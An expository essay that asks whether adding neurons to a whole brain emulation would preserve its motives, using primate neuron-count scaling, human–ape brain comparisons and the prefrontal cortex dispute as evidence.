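# Does enlarging a brain preserve its motives? The evidence from primate brain evolution

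## The claim about enlarged emulations and the logic of the test

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of making an artificial intelligence by building a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The idea interests people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, because an emulated person would presumably start with a person's wants, while nobody knows a dependable way to give good goals to a machine designed from scratch. Some people also propose making the emulation more capable than the original person, for instance by adding neurons. Primate evolution offers a partial test of whether the enlarged emulation would still want the same things. By neuron count, the human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain, yet humans and other apes want different things.

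### What an emulation copies

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reserves the word "emulation" for models that recreate the brain's internal architecture and let the behavior follow from it. A model that only matches the outward behavior is a simulation, and a chatbot that has learned to write like people is closer to a simulation than an emulation. Older writing often uses the word "upload", which Sotala (2012) uses in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* to mean a mind that was originally human and now runs as software.

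Making an emulation takes two kinds of knowledge. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo mostly skeptical of the idea's usefulness, calls them scanning and functionalization. Scanning records which neurons in one particular brain connect to which, through what synapses, and how strongly. The memo estimates that a human brain has 170 trillion synapses and that each takes about 100 bits to describe, for a total of roughly 2 petabytes. Telling synapses apart requires a resolution of about 15 nanometers. The methods that reach it on any useful scale work on dead tissue, usually in slices, so the scan destroys the brain.

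Functionalization means knowing the rules by which neurons compute and change. Neuroscientists understand the fast rules, which govern how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds, fairly well. They understand less about the slow rules, which govern how synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish over hours and days. According to the memo, these slow changes are sensitive to small chemical differences. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore resemble the original person after years on a drug, recognizable but with a changed personality. Even an emulation of the original size would preserve the original's motives only as accurately as its builders had copied the chemistry.

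Work on brain emulation has so far reached only very small animals. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* both list three requirements: recording the activity of neurons, mapping their wiring, and building a digital model from the two. Researchers have now mapped the wiring of the adult fruit fly and of *C. elegans*, a millimeter-long worm. The most advanced simulation of a whole organism is of the worm, and it reproduces basic movements but cannot learn. Asimov Press expects the first emulations of fruit flies or fish larvae within years. The 2026 memo puts human emulations decades away, unless much more capable AI speeds up the work.

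The argument for expecting human motives in an emulation is that a person's motives sit somewhere in the brain, so a complete copy includes them, and nobody has to locate them or write them down. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes the technology as a possible source of software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human" brains. Some also hold that engineers could emulate a brain without working out how it functions, a view that *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* disputes. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about a plan to upload researchers and run them fast, finds it plausible that an upload would come with a better guarantee of good behavior than a language model.

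*Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, accepts that an emulation would probably share the motives of its original but raises two concerns. Those motives might not last in an environment as strange as a computer, and human motives include selfishness and cruelty. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) share the second concern in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. They expect a naive copy of the human brain to reproduce its weaknesses as well as its strengths, and would rather copy only particular useful properties.

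### Augmentation, and the further claim about adding neurons

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard version of the enlargement idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He lists four ways of choosing what a very capable AI will want. Its makers can write the goals in directly, restrict the system to modest goals within a narrow domain, or give it a procedure for working out what people would want on reflection. The fourth way is augmentation, which means starting from a system whose motives are already acceptable and making it more capable. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives brain emulations as the example and says they are likely to have human desires "at least at the start".

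Augmentation doesn't create good motives, so it depends on the existing ones surviving the process. John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) describes two ways it could go wrong. It might exaggerate existing flaws. Danaher would welcome a superintelligent Florence Nightingale but be horrified by a superintelligent Hitler. Or it might corrupt motives that were benign. His example is a very rational human who becomes an anti-natalist, someone who thinks it wrong to bring people into existence, and concludes that the human race ought to end. In the Hitler case, the motives stay the same and only the power grows, so the remedy is to choose someone else. Choosing someone else doesn't help if enlargement itself changes what the candidate wants. The primate evidence bears on this second possibility.

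An emulation can be made more capable by running it on faster hardware, which gives it more thinking time per hour, or by copying it, which gives more workers of the same kind. Both methods leave its wiring unchanged, whereas adding neurons makes a different brain. Sotala gives a reason to expect gains from something like adding neurons: brain size seems to correlate with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species, so a mind with more parallel processing power might be more intelligent in general, with something like a larger working memory and more trains of thought at once.

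The further claim is that adding neurons evenly would be a mild intervention. An engineer who adds the same proportion of neurons everywhere singles out no circuit for change, introduces no new cell type or chemical, and preserves the balance between the parts. The engineer also doesn't need to know what each part does, which suits emulation because its appeal is that it can copy a brain without understanding it. But Sotala's correlations concern only ability and give no reason to think that motives would stay the same. He warns separately that a mind which alters its own motivations may become worse at pursuing its original goals. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* doubts the whole approach, arguing that making a person much smarter is a far larger intervention than the drugs that already change personalities. The claim that even enlargement is mild is inferred from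 the evenness of the change, and evidence about real brains of different sizes could support or undermine it.

### Kinds of enlargement, kinds of motive

"Enlarging a brain" can mean at least three things. Uniform enlargement multiplies every population of neurons by the same factor and keeps cell types and wiring rules unchanged. If the cortex trebles, so does the hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the brain that regulates hunger, thirst, sex and body temperature, among other things. Allometric scaling is the kind of growth that biologists find when they compare related animals: parts increase at different but regular rates as the whole gets larger. The usual description is a power law,

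y = a·x^b,

where x is the size of one part, y the size of another, and a and b are constants. When b equals 1 the two parts keep their proportion. Suppose that b were 1.2 for the cortex measured against the brainstem, a figure assumed purely for illustration. A brainstem ten times larger would then go with a cortex about sixteen times larger, and the cortex would have gained on the brainstem without any departure from the rule. Cortex-only enlargement, finally, adds neurons to the cortex, the folded outer layer that does much of the work of perception, planning and language, and to nothing else.

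The definition of uniform enlargement does not settle which wiring rule should stay fixed. By the memo's figures, each human neuron has about 2,000 synapses on average. An engineer who doubles the number of neurons can keep that average, which cuts the chance that any given pair of neurons connects directly by about half. Or the engineer can keep that chance the same, which requires twice as many synapses per neuron.

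To the extent that the human brain is an enlarged ape brain, the enlargement seems to have been allometric, with some parts growing more than others, rather than uniform. If it changed motives, the cause might be the shift in proportions, which a uniform enlargement would avoid. If it left motives alone, an engineer could still not be sure that enlarging a brain in other proportions would do the same. The comparison with apes is therefore only indirect evidence about uniform enlargement.

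A motive is something an animal or person is disposed to seek or avoid for its own sake. Some motives, such as hunger and the aversion to being burned, are innate drives that genes largely build. Others are learned. A person learns to want a particular football team to win the league, though the wish presumably grows out of something inborn, such as a liking for company or for being on the winning side. Two animals with identical drives can end up with different learned goals.

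Motives also differ from abilities, and behavior depends on both. A chimpanzee that does nothing while another struggles to reach some food may not care, or may not have understood that the other wants help. If a larger brain makes an animal better at remembering who did it a favor, the animal may look more generous even though its motives haven't changed. Anyone who infers motives from behavior has to rule out differences in ability, which is often difficult with animals that cannot talk.

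The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain roughly into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, chiefly the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, learns within a lifetime. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the innate drives and the reward signals that guide this learning. If the anatomy supports this division, an animal with a larger learning subsystem and an unchanged steering subsystem would be cleverer but have the same drives. Its goals might still differ, because what it comes to want would depend partly on what it can now learn.

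### The argument from apes and its rivals

With those distinctions in hand, the tempting argument runs as follows:

1. The human brain is an enlarged ape brain.
2. Humans do not share the motives of apes.
3. Therefore enlarging a brain changes its motives.

The argument's conclusion is that an enlarged emulation's motives would diverge from human ones, as human motives diverged from those of apes. Researchers can check the two premises, and both are at least roughly defensible. But the conclusion does not follow from them without the further assumption that size was the only relevant thing that changed. The gap between human and ape motives has at least three possible explanations, with very different implications for an emulation.

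One possibility is that a brain with several times as many neurons has different motives simply because it is larger. A bigger cortex might, for example, send so many more connections down to older brain structures that it overrides drives that govern a smaller-brained animal. If so, motives should vary with brain size. Species with brains of similar size should have similar motives once ecology is accounted for, and breeding an animal for a larger brain should change its motives as well as its abilities. People with abnormally small brains should lack some of what is distinctively human in their motives. The hypothalamus and its neighbors should look about as one would predict for a primate brain of human size, since this explanation requires no other change in them.

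Alternatively, evolution may have rebuilt the motivational circuits while the brain was growing. This is called reorganization, a change in a brain's proportions, wiring, cell types or chemistry beyond what its size predicts. An unexpected increase in the fibers that deliver dopamine to some region would count as reorganization, but cortical growth that follows the power law would not, however large. Dopamine is a neuromodulator, a chemical that changes how large groups of neurons respond and learn. If this explanation is right, anatomists should find reorganization in the circuits that deal with reward and social life, and geneticists should find the mutations behind it. Two species with equally large brains could also differ sharply in temperament, and a person with a very small brain could have fully human motives. Of the three explanations, this one is the most reassuring for augmentation,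 because an engineer who only adds neurons does not repeat what evolution did to the circuits. The history of human motives would then be no precedent for the emulation's motives.

The remaining possibility is that humans and apes have similar drives and differ mainly in what they learn. On this view, both want approval, but humans also have language and several thousand years of accumulated custom, so the same drive can lead some of them to take monastic vows. The two species should then be more alike in infancy and diverge as they learn. Apes that grow up among people should behave somewhat more like humans, and human societies should differ widely in what their members pursue. The steering subsystem should show little change beyond what size predicts, as it should under the first explanation, so anatomy alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

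Under this third explanation, an enlarged emulation would keep its human drives, but it would go on learning with more capacity than any human has had, and might arrive at goals that nobody foresaw. Danaher's anti-natalist is an example, since that person may start with ordinary concerns and be led by a stronger intellect to troubling conclusions. The third explanation also overlaps with the first. If larger brains learn more, and learning more changes what an animal wants, then size changes motives indirectly. An engineer might be able to control this indirect effect through the emulation's upbringing and experience, but these would do little about a direct effect of size.

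All three could be partly true. There was plenty of time for several changes to evolve at once, and culture may itself have favored genes that suited it.

Another weakness of the comparison is that living apes are cousins of humans, not their ancestors. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated roughly six or seven million years ago, and both have been evolving since. If humans share food more readily than chimpanzees do, human ancestors may have become more generous, or chimpanzee ancestors less so, and only the first change could be related to the growth of the human brain. Other apes help to decide such cases. If chimpanzees share a trait with gorillas and orangutans, the common ancestor probably had it too, and the change probably happened in the human lineage. This is still an inference, because fossil skulls show roughly how large an extinct animal's brain was, but there is no comparable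 record of its motives.

### How much the gap proves

Someone unsure whether brain size affects motives can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to work out how much the difference between human and ape motives should change their view. The calculation requires numbers, and the ones below are assumed only to show how the reasoning works.

Let H be the hypothesis that an enlargement like the human one is enough to change motives with no other change to the brain. Start at 50% for H. If H is true, a gap between human and ape motives is almost certain, say 99% likely. Everything then turns on how likely the gap would be if H were false:

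P(H | gap) = P(gap | H)·P(H) / [P(gap | H)·P(H) + P(gap | not H)·P(not H)]

Human brains differ from ape brains in more than size, and these other differences could well have produced a gap on their own. If they made a gap 90% likely, the formula gives 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.45), or about 52%. Observing the gap then raises the estimate by only about two percentage points, from 50%.

If only size had changed, a gap might have been just 10% likely if H were false. The same observation would then give H a probability of 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.05), or about 91%. The observation and the probability of a gap if H is true are the same in both cases, but here a gap has fewer other possible causes. In the earlier case, a reader who thinks 90% is too high a probability for a gap if H is false, and would put it at 50%, gets about 66% for H, which is some support but far from proof.

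The ratio of the two likelihoods, 0.99 to 0.90, is 1.1, so each independent comparison of this quality multiplies the odds on H by 1.1. It would take about 24 of them to match the single clean comparison, whose ratio is 9.9. Comparisons with more great apes would not be independent, because each would involve the same human brain and the same accompanying changes.

The test could have been informative. If humans and apes had turned out to want the same things, which had a 1% chance under H and a 10% chance otherwise, the estimate for H would have fallen from 50% to about 9%. A threefold enlargement that left motives unchanged would have been strong evidence that size has little effect on them. But humans and apes want different things, as nearly every theory predicted.

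Other comparisons help separate the effect of brain size from other influences. Chimpanzees and bonobos have brains of similar size, so any difference in their temperaments needs another cause. Finding one would be a reason to keep the assumed 90% high, but it would not show that size has no effect. Researchers can use surveys of many species to test whether motives vary with brain size after accounting for kinship and way of life. People whose brains are as small as an ape's, and guppies that experimenters have bred for larger brains, better isolate the effect of size because much of the genetic background stays the same. However, a mutation that shrinks a brain may also damage it, and breeding for size can change other traits.

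## Neuron counts: the human brain against the primate pattern

The argument from apes rests on the premise that the human brain is an enlarged ape brain, and the best support for this comes from neuron counts. Good counts are recent. In 2007, a Brazilian group asked senior neuroscientists for the original source of the long-standing textbook figure of 100 billion neurons in the human brain, and none could cite one (Herculano-Houzel, *The Human Brain in Numbers*, 2009).

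Brains of equal size can have very different numbers of neurons, and a smaller brain can have more than a larger one. The capybara, a rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons, while a capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has 3.7 billion. Before biologists had neuron counts, they compared brains by size and assumed that brains of equal size had about equal numbers of neurons.

### Counting neurons by dissolving tissue

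Neuron density varies across the brain. In human gray matter, the back of the cortex has about 31 million neurons per gram and the front about 19 million, so an estimate made by counting the cells in a few slices and multiplying by the brain's volume can be badly wrong. The isotropic fractionator, a method that Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005, avoids this problem by destroying the tissue's structure. Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*, describe using it on human cortex.

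The researchers first hardened the tissue in a fixative for about a day and a half and cut it into regions. They then ground each region in a glass homogenizer with a detergent, which breaks open the outer membranes of cells but leaves the nuclei whole. They brought the resulting liquid to a known volume and kept it moving so that the loose nuclei stayed evenly spread, which is what "isotropic" means here. A dye that binds to DNA made the nuclei visible under a fluorescence microscope. The researchers counted the nuclei in small samples at least four times and multiplied the average density by the total volume. Since each cell should have one nucleus, this gives the number of cells of all kinds.

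To count the neurons, they stained another sample with an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons. They checked at least 500 nuclei for the stain and multiplied the stained share by the total number of cells. For example, if a piece of cortex yields 200 milliliters of liquid with 5 million nuclei per milliliter, it had 1 billion cells. If 30% of the nuclei carry the stain, 300 million of those cells were neurons.

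The count assumes that researchers have collected all the cells and that every cell has exactly one nucleus, as *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* states for the same method in fish. Nuclei lost in the grinding would lower the count, as would neurons without NeuN, such as the large Purkinje cells, which are a tiny minority in the cerebellum. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* found that fractionators agree well with stereology, which means counting cells under a microscope in systematically chosen samples of sliced tissue. For a chimpanzee's primary visual cortex, researchers estimated 658 million neurons with fractionators and 695 million with stereology, a difference of about 5%.

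### The human count and the scaling rules

Azevedo, Carvalho, Grinberg and colleagues used the method on the brains of four men, aged 50, 51, 54 and 71, who had died without neurological disease (*Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*, 2009). The brains weighed 1.5 kilograms on average and had a mean of 86.1 billion neurons (standard deviation 8.1 billion). They had nearly as many other cells, 84.6 billion, although textbooks had said there were ten times as many other cells as neurons.

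The neurons are very unevenly distributed. The cortex and the white matter beneath it make up 82% of the brain's mass but have only 16 billion neurons, or 19% of the total. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that helps coordinate movement and some kinds of thought, has 69 billion neurons in a tenth of the mass. The rest of the brain has about 690 million, less than 1%. It includes the hypothalamus and the brainstem, the core of Byrnes's steering subsystem, but also the striatum, which belongs to his learning subsystem, and the thalamus.

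Whether 86 billion neurons is a normal number for a primate depends on how brain mass scales with neuron number in other species. Herculano-Houzel's group fitted power laws in which brain mass is proportional to the number of neurons raised to a power b. Across rodents, b is about 1.55, so a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 35 times as much. Across primates, b is only 1.056, so a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about eleven times as much. The exponents differ because larger rodent brains have larger neurons, counting all their branches, while primate neurons have roughly the same average size in small and large brains.

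The rules yield a prediction for any brain mass. Starting from the capuchin and scaling up to 1.5 kilograms gives

3.7 billion × (1500/52)^(1/1.056) ≈ 89 billion neurons.

Starting from the capybara and using the rodent exponent gives

1.6 billion × (1500/75)^(1/1.55) ≈ 11 billion.

Herculano-Houzel used all the species in each group and got similar totals, together with separate predictions for the cortex and cerebellum:

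| | Rodent brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Primate brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Human brain (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 or 70 billion | 69 billion |

The human brain has about 7% fewer neurons than the primate scaling rule predicts, and seven times as many as the rodent rule predicts. This is the main evidence for calling it a scaled-up primate brain, and it is fairly impressive because the primate rule was derived without human data. According to BioNumbers' *Cellular composition of primate brains*, the original measurements covered six primate species, from marmosets to macaques. A rhesus macaque's brain weighs 70 to 80 grams, so the prediction extrapolates to a brain about twenty times as heavy.

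Neuron counts for the human cortex and cerebellum match the primate predictions less closely than the count for the whole brain does. The cortex has 16 billion neurons, more than a third below the predicted 25 billion, though Herculano-Houzel describes it as slightly below expectation. The cerebellum is harder to judge because the paper gives its predicted count as 70 billion in one place and 61 billion in another. These regional predictions are rough. The predicted masses of the cortex and cerebellum add up to more than the 1.5-kilogram mass of the whole brain, which can happen when each part has its own fitted curve. Still, if the human cortex has an unusual number of neurons, it has too few for a primate brain of that mass.

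### Great apes: mostly estimates

The commonly quoted totals are 28 billion neurons for the chimpanzee and 33 billion for the gorilla, which would give humans roughly three times as many. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) presents both figures as predictions from the primate rule, not as counts from dissolved chimpanzee or gorilla brains. The measurements behind them cover only parts of ape brains. Her group counted cells in the cerebella of several orangutans and one gorilla, and found that the counts correctly predicted the sizes of both the cerebellum and the cortex in those animals. The chimpanzee visual cortex has also been measured, at 658 to 695 million neurons.

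The ape totals were calculated from the primate rule, so they can't serve as independent evidence that apes and humans both follow it. *Are Oligodendrocytes the Culprits or Victims in Alzheimer's Disease*, a review that draws on earlier work, reports that humans have only twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees in a brain about three times the size. If so, human cortical neurons would be about two-thirds as densely packed as a chimpanzee's, a bigger drop than the rule implies. The low cortical count in the table also suggests a bigger drop. The extra human cortex may therefore consist partly of more neurons and partly of more space around each one, filled with branches, fibers and supporting cells.

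The chapter also applies the rule to extinct relatives, using skull volume to estimate their neuron counts. *Australopithecus* and its close relatives had an estimated 27 to 35 billion neurons, the same range as living chimpanzees and gorillas. The estimate for *Homo erectus* is 62 billion, and those for Neanderthals fall within the modern human range. These estimates assume that skull volume gives brain mass and that the rule held for extinct species. They still suggest that most of the growth in neuron number happened after the human and chimpanzee lineages separated.

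If the rule holds for apes, a gorilla has about three times as many neurons as a baboon, and a human about three times as many as a gorilla. If a threefold increase is enough to remake an animal's motives, gorillas should differ from baboons about as deeply as humans differ from gorillas. But the two increases could have different effects. Herculano-Houzel suggests that abilities may rise faster than neuron number, or jump at some threshold, and the same could be true of motives.

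### Unequal growth

The neuron counts rule out uniform enlargement, which the phrase "scaled-up primate brain" may suggest. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compared each brain part with the "rest of brain" across 41 mammal species. The "rest of brain" includes everything from the brainstem to the striatum, but excludes the cortex, the cerebellum and the olfactory bulb, which handles smell.

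The smallest primate in their data is the mouse lemur, which has 22.3 million neurons in its cortex and, by their ratio, about 11 million in the rest of brain. Humans have about 63 times as many neurons in the rest of brain, more than 700 times as many in the cortex, and only about twice as many in the olfactory bulb. If the mouse lemur's brain were enlarged uniformly until its rest of brain had as many neurons as a human's, its cortex would have 1.4 billion neurons, less than a tenth of the number in a human cortex.

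Across primates, the number of neurons in the cortex rises with the number in the rest of brain raised to the power 1.391, and the number in the cerebellum rises with the power 1.315. When the number of neurons in the rest of brain doubles, the number in the cortex therefore rises about 2.6-fold. In rodents and several other groups, the exponent for the cortex is about 1.05, so the two grow almost in proportion, and the cortex has about two neurons for every one in the rest of brain whatever the animal's size. In this respect, the brains of large rodents are closer to enlarged versions of small ones than the brains of large primates are.

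The ratio of cortical neurons to those in the rest of the brain is 2.0 in the mouse lemur, 20.5 in the squirrel monkey and 23.7 in humans, but it is highest in the sample in the bonnet macaque, at 27.1. This counts against one version of the idea that size changes motives. If human motives came from a cortex that outnumbers the older structures and so overrides their drives, the bonnet macaque's motives should have changed at least as much in the same direction. The ratio alone therefore can't explain why humans want different things. The difference might instead come from the absolute number of cortical neurons, or from something about the connections that the ratio doesn't measure.

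The data include no great apes, so we have to estimate their ratio from the rule. With an exponent of 1.391, the ratio should rise with the number of cortical neurons to the power 0.28. If a chimpanzee has between a third and a half as many cortical neurons as a human, scaling down from the human value gives it a ratio of roughly 17 to 20. This estimate is rough because the fitted curve accounts for just 38% of the variation in the ratio among primates, and monkeys differ from each other by more than the predicted difference between chimpanzees and humans. If the estimate is about right, the step from ape to human changed the balance between cortex and rest of brain by perhaps 20% to 35%, much less than the difference between a mouse lemur and a macaque. On this one measure, the growth that separates humans from apes would be closer to uniform than primate growth in general.

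Humans have more cerebellar neurons relative to the rest of brain than other primates in the data, but brain size seems to account for most of the difference. The human ratio is 100 to 1, and the next highest, the capuchin's, is 40 to 1. Scaling up from the capuchin with the exponent of 1.315 predicts a ratio of about 85 to 1 for a brain with as many rest-of-brain neurons as the human one. This agreement is partly built in, because the human value was among the data used to fit the exponent. It is unclear whether the great apes had already evolved relatively large cerebella. Some earlier studies of brain volume found signs of faster cerebellar growth in apes, but *Phylogenetic comparative analysis of the cerebello-cerebral system in 34 species* found no statistical evidence that ape cerebella are large for the rest of their brains.

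"Scaled-up primate brain" therefore means a brain whose parts have grown unequally, in a regular pattern. The human brain has roughly the proportions expected of a primate brain its size, and these differ from the proportions of a small primate's brain. Uniform enlargement would break the pattern. Doubling every population of neurons in a human brain would leave the cortical ratio at 23.7, whereas primates with more neurons in the rest of brain tend to have a higher ratio.

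### Disputes over the human figure

The count of 86 billion comes from four male brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) argues that four brains are too few to support such an exact number. He reconstructed the individual counts from the published mean, spread and range as 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. The 95% confidence interval for the mean of these four values runs from about 73 to 99 billion.

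He compared this with the only other whole-brain study he could find, in which Lent's group counted the neurons of five women aged 71 to 84. The women averaged 67.3 billion neurons, with an interval of 61.5 to 73.1 billion, so the two intervals barely touch. Their brains were lighter, at 1,291 grams against 1,509, but adjusting in proportion to weight would raise their average only to 78.6 billion. Brain weight also didn't correlate with neuron number among the five women. Age, sex and undetected differences in laboratory procedure are all possible explanations, and Goriely thinks there isn't enough data to tell which is right.

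Lent (2025) defends the figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. He stresses how hard it is to obtain and process human brains after death, and recommends caution in using the numbers. Lent helped to invent the method and led the group that counted the women's brains, so he knows the data well but is not a neutral judge. His reply explains why the samples are small, but it doesn't make the average more precise.

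The uncertainty has a limited effect on the comparison with other primates. For a brain of 1,291 grams, the primate rule predicts about 81 billion neurons, so the women's average falls about 17% short, compared with 7% for the men's. The claim that humans have exactly the expected number is therefore too strong. But even the lowest of the nine counts, 62 billion, is several times what a rodent brain of that size would have and nearly twice the estimate for a gorilla. Errors in the method matter less if they affect every species alike, though for most other species, too, researchers have counted neurons in only a few brains.

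Larger samples exist for parts of the human brain. *Do age and sex impact on the absolute cell numbers* examined 32 medial temporal lobes, a region that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala, and found 34% more neurons there in men than in women. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues counted neurons in the cortex of 43 cognitively healthy people and got an average of 10.2 billion, well below the 16 billion in the table, partly because they counted only gray matter and left out the medial temporal lobe. Older stereological studies gave around 19 billion for women and 23 billion for men. The choice of method can therefore change the estimate for the human cortex by about a factor of two, so comparing a human count from one method with an ape count from another would mean very little.

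Cortical neuron counts also vary widely among people. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, reports a range of 7.2 to 14.4 billion in the study of 43 people. Some of that spread is presumably counting error, but if much of it is real, healthy people can differ in cortical neuron number by as much as the average human differs from a chimpanzee on the twofold estimate. Nobody compared these people's motives, but it would be surprising if those at the bottom of the range had wanted things in the way that apes do. Differences within a species may also work differently from those between species. Herculano-Houzel warns against applying the primate rule to individuals, and reports preliminary data in which rats with larger brains did not have more neurons.

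### What a neuron count leaves out

Even a perfect neuron count would be a limited guide to what a brain does. According to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, the evidence that neuron number drives cognitive performance is ambiguous even in primates, the most studied group. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* argues that human abilities depend on what happens at the level of cells as well as on the size of the cortex. Both papers are about ability. The link between neuron number and motives has been studied much less, and there is no obvious reason for it to be stronger.

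The fractionator destroys the wiring, so evidence about connections has to come from elsewhere. Some of this evidence indicates that wiring changes with size even when evolution follows the usual primate pattern. According to *In the Light of Evolution*, the number of cortical neurons that send a fiber into the white matter, which carries the long-distance connections, grows only as the total number of cortical neurons to the power 0.841. A cortex with three times as many neurons then has about 2.5 times as many with long-distance fibers, so the fraction with such fibers falls by about 16%. Connections are therefore more local in larger primate brains, a change that neuron totals alone don't show.

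The regions in the counts are also very broad. A total for the whole cortex cannot settle whether its front part, the prefrontal cortex, is larger in humans than one would predict, which anatomists still dispute. The hypothalamus is even harder to assess because the published figures combine it with the brainstem, thalamus and striatum. It could have grown or shrunk considerably relative to its neighbors without changing how well humans fit the primate rule. The method also cannot detect changes in brain chemistry. If the same number of dopamine neurons had grown twice as many fibers into the striatum, the count would be the same, because fibers have no nuclei to count.

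## Human departures from ape proportions and brain chemistry

The human brain as a whole has close to the number of neurons that the primate pattern predicts, but a particular region or chemical could still be far from the pattern. That would matter because the argument from apes depends on size being the only relevant change. Anatomists have argued longest over the prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe in front of the areas that control movement. People use it to plan, choose and hold back impulses. Other researchers have compared deeper structures that deal with reward and emotion, and the chemicals that act in them.

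### Measuring a departure

To test whether a part of the human brain is unusually large, researchers measure that part in other primates, along with a reference such as the whole cortex. They plot the two on logarithmic scales, where a power law becomes a straight line, and fit a line through the species. The line predicts the size of the part in a primate whose reference measurement matches the human one. The human departure is the difference between the actual and predicted sizes, and it means little unless it is large compared with the usual scatter of species around the line. Close relatives also resemble each other by descent, so ten species of macaque provide much less than ten independent data points. Phylogenetic methods use the family tree to allow for this.

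The result can depend heavily on the researchers' choices. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, measured the cortex in brain scans of 60 humans, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaques. The average macaque had 4.4 cubic centimeters of prefrontal gray matter out of 34.4 in the whole cortex, and the average chimpanzee had 23.2 out of 134. A line through these two points has an exponent of 1.22. Humans have 512 cubic centimeters of cortical gray matter, so the prediction for their prefrontal cortex is

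23.2 × (512/134)^1.22 ≈ 119 cubic centimeters.

The measured average is 105, so the human prefrontal cortex is about 12% smaller than expected. With the primary visual cortex as the reference, it is 28% larger than expected in the same scans. The table below gives the calculation for three references and two ways of drawing the prefrontal boundary. One boundary follows differences in the cortex's layers of cells. The other is a shortcut that includes everything in front of the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibers between the hemispheres.

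| Reference | Prediction with the cell-layer boundary (measured: 105 cm³) | Prediction with the callosum boundary (measured: 77 cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| All cortical gray matter | 119 cm³ (humans 12% below) | 100 cm³ (humans 23% below) |
| Primary visual cortex | 82 cm³ (humans 28% above) | 68 cm³ (humans 14% above) |
| Primary motor cortex | 32 cm³ (humans at 3.3 times) | 25 cm³ (humans at 3 times) |

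A line through two species always fits perfectly, so we can't calculate a margin of error for these predictions. Donahue and colleagues thought even three species were too few to test whether humans are exceptional. But the choice of reference matters, because the table shows that from chimpanzee to human the whole cortex nearly quadrupled, while the visual area less than doubled and the motor area grew by only about 40%. The motor comparison is the least reliable because macaques have an unusually small motor cortex.

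The choice of species can also change whether humans appear to have more or less prefrontal cortex than predicted. Scaling up from macaques alone, on the assumption that the prefrontal share of the cortex stays constant, predicts about 65 cubic centimeters for humans, and the actual volume is 60% larger. Adding the chimpanzee, whose prefrontal share is higher than a macaque's, raises the prediction enough to turn this excess into the 12% shortfall.

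### The prefrontal dispute

Barton and Venditti (2013), in *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large*, analyzed five independent data sets with phylogenetic methods. They found that human frontal lobes, and specific regions within them, are about as large as expected from the size of other brain structures. They also estimated how fast the relative size of the frontal cortex changed along each branch of the primate family tree. The rate on the human branch was unremarkable, and the rates on some other branches were significantly higher.

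Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, reached a similar conclusion by counting neurons. They used the isotropic fractionator to count cells in one hemisphere from a single brain of each of eight primate species. In humans and the other primates alike, the region in front of the corpus callosum had about 8% of the cortex's neurons. They proposed that the human prefrontal cortex is most distinctive for its absolute number of neurons, which would be about 1.3 billion if the whole cortex has 16 billion. According to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, the seven nonhuman species were two macaques, a baboon, a marmoset, a galago, an owl monkey and a capuchin. None of these is an ape, so the count is only indirect evidence about the step from ape to human.

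Smaers, Gómez-Robles and colleagues (2017), in *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans*, came to the opposite view, finding that separate lines for humans, great apes and other primates fit the data better than a single line. They used two sets of measurements based on the cortex's cell structure, their own from 19 species and one from 13 species that the German anatomist Korbinian Brodmann published in 1909. The review *The prefrontal cortex* gives Brodmann's figures for the prefrontal share of the cortical surface as 29% in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and 11.5% in rhesus macaques.

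The prefrontal cortex seems to have outgrown the frontal motor areas in the common ancestor of all apes, at least 19 million years ago. It probably began to outgrow the visual cortex in the ancestors of great apes and humans, roughly 15 to 19 million years ago. It seems to have outgrown the other association areas, the regions of cortex that combine information from several senses, only in the human lineage.

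The groups disagree partly because they measured different things. In the human brain that Gabi and colleagues examined, the prefrontal region had 10% of the cortical gray matter and 8% of the neurons. In their macaques, the figures were 7.6% and 7.35%. The human share was therefore about a third larger than the macaque share by volume, but only 9% larger by number of neurons. Human prefrontal neurons are widely spaced, and Donahue and colleagues suggest that the extra volume is partly additional synaptic machinery.

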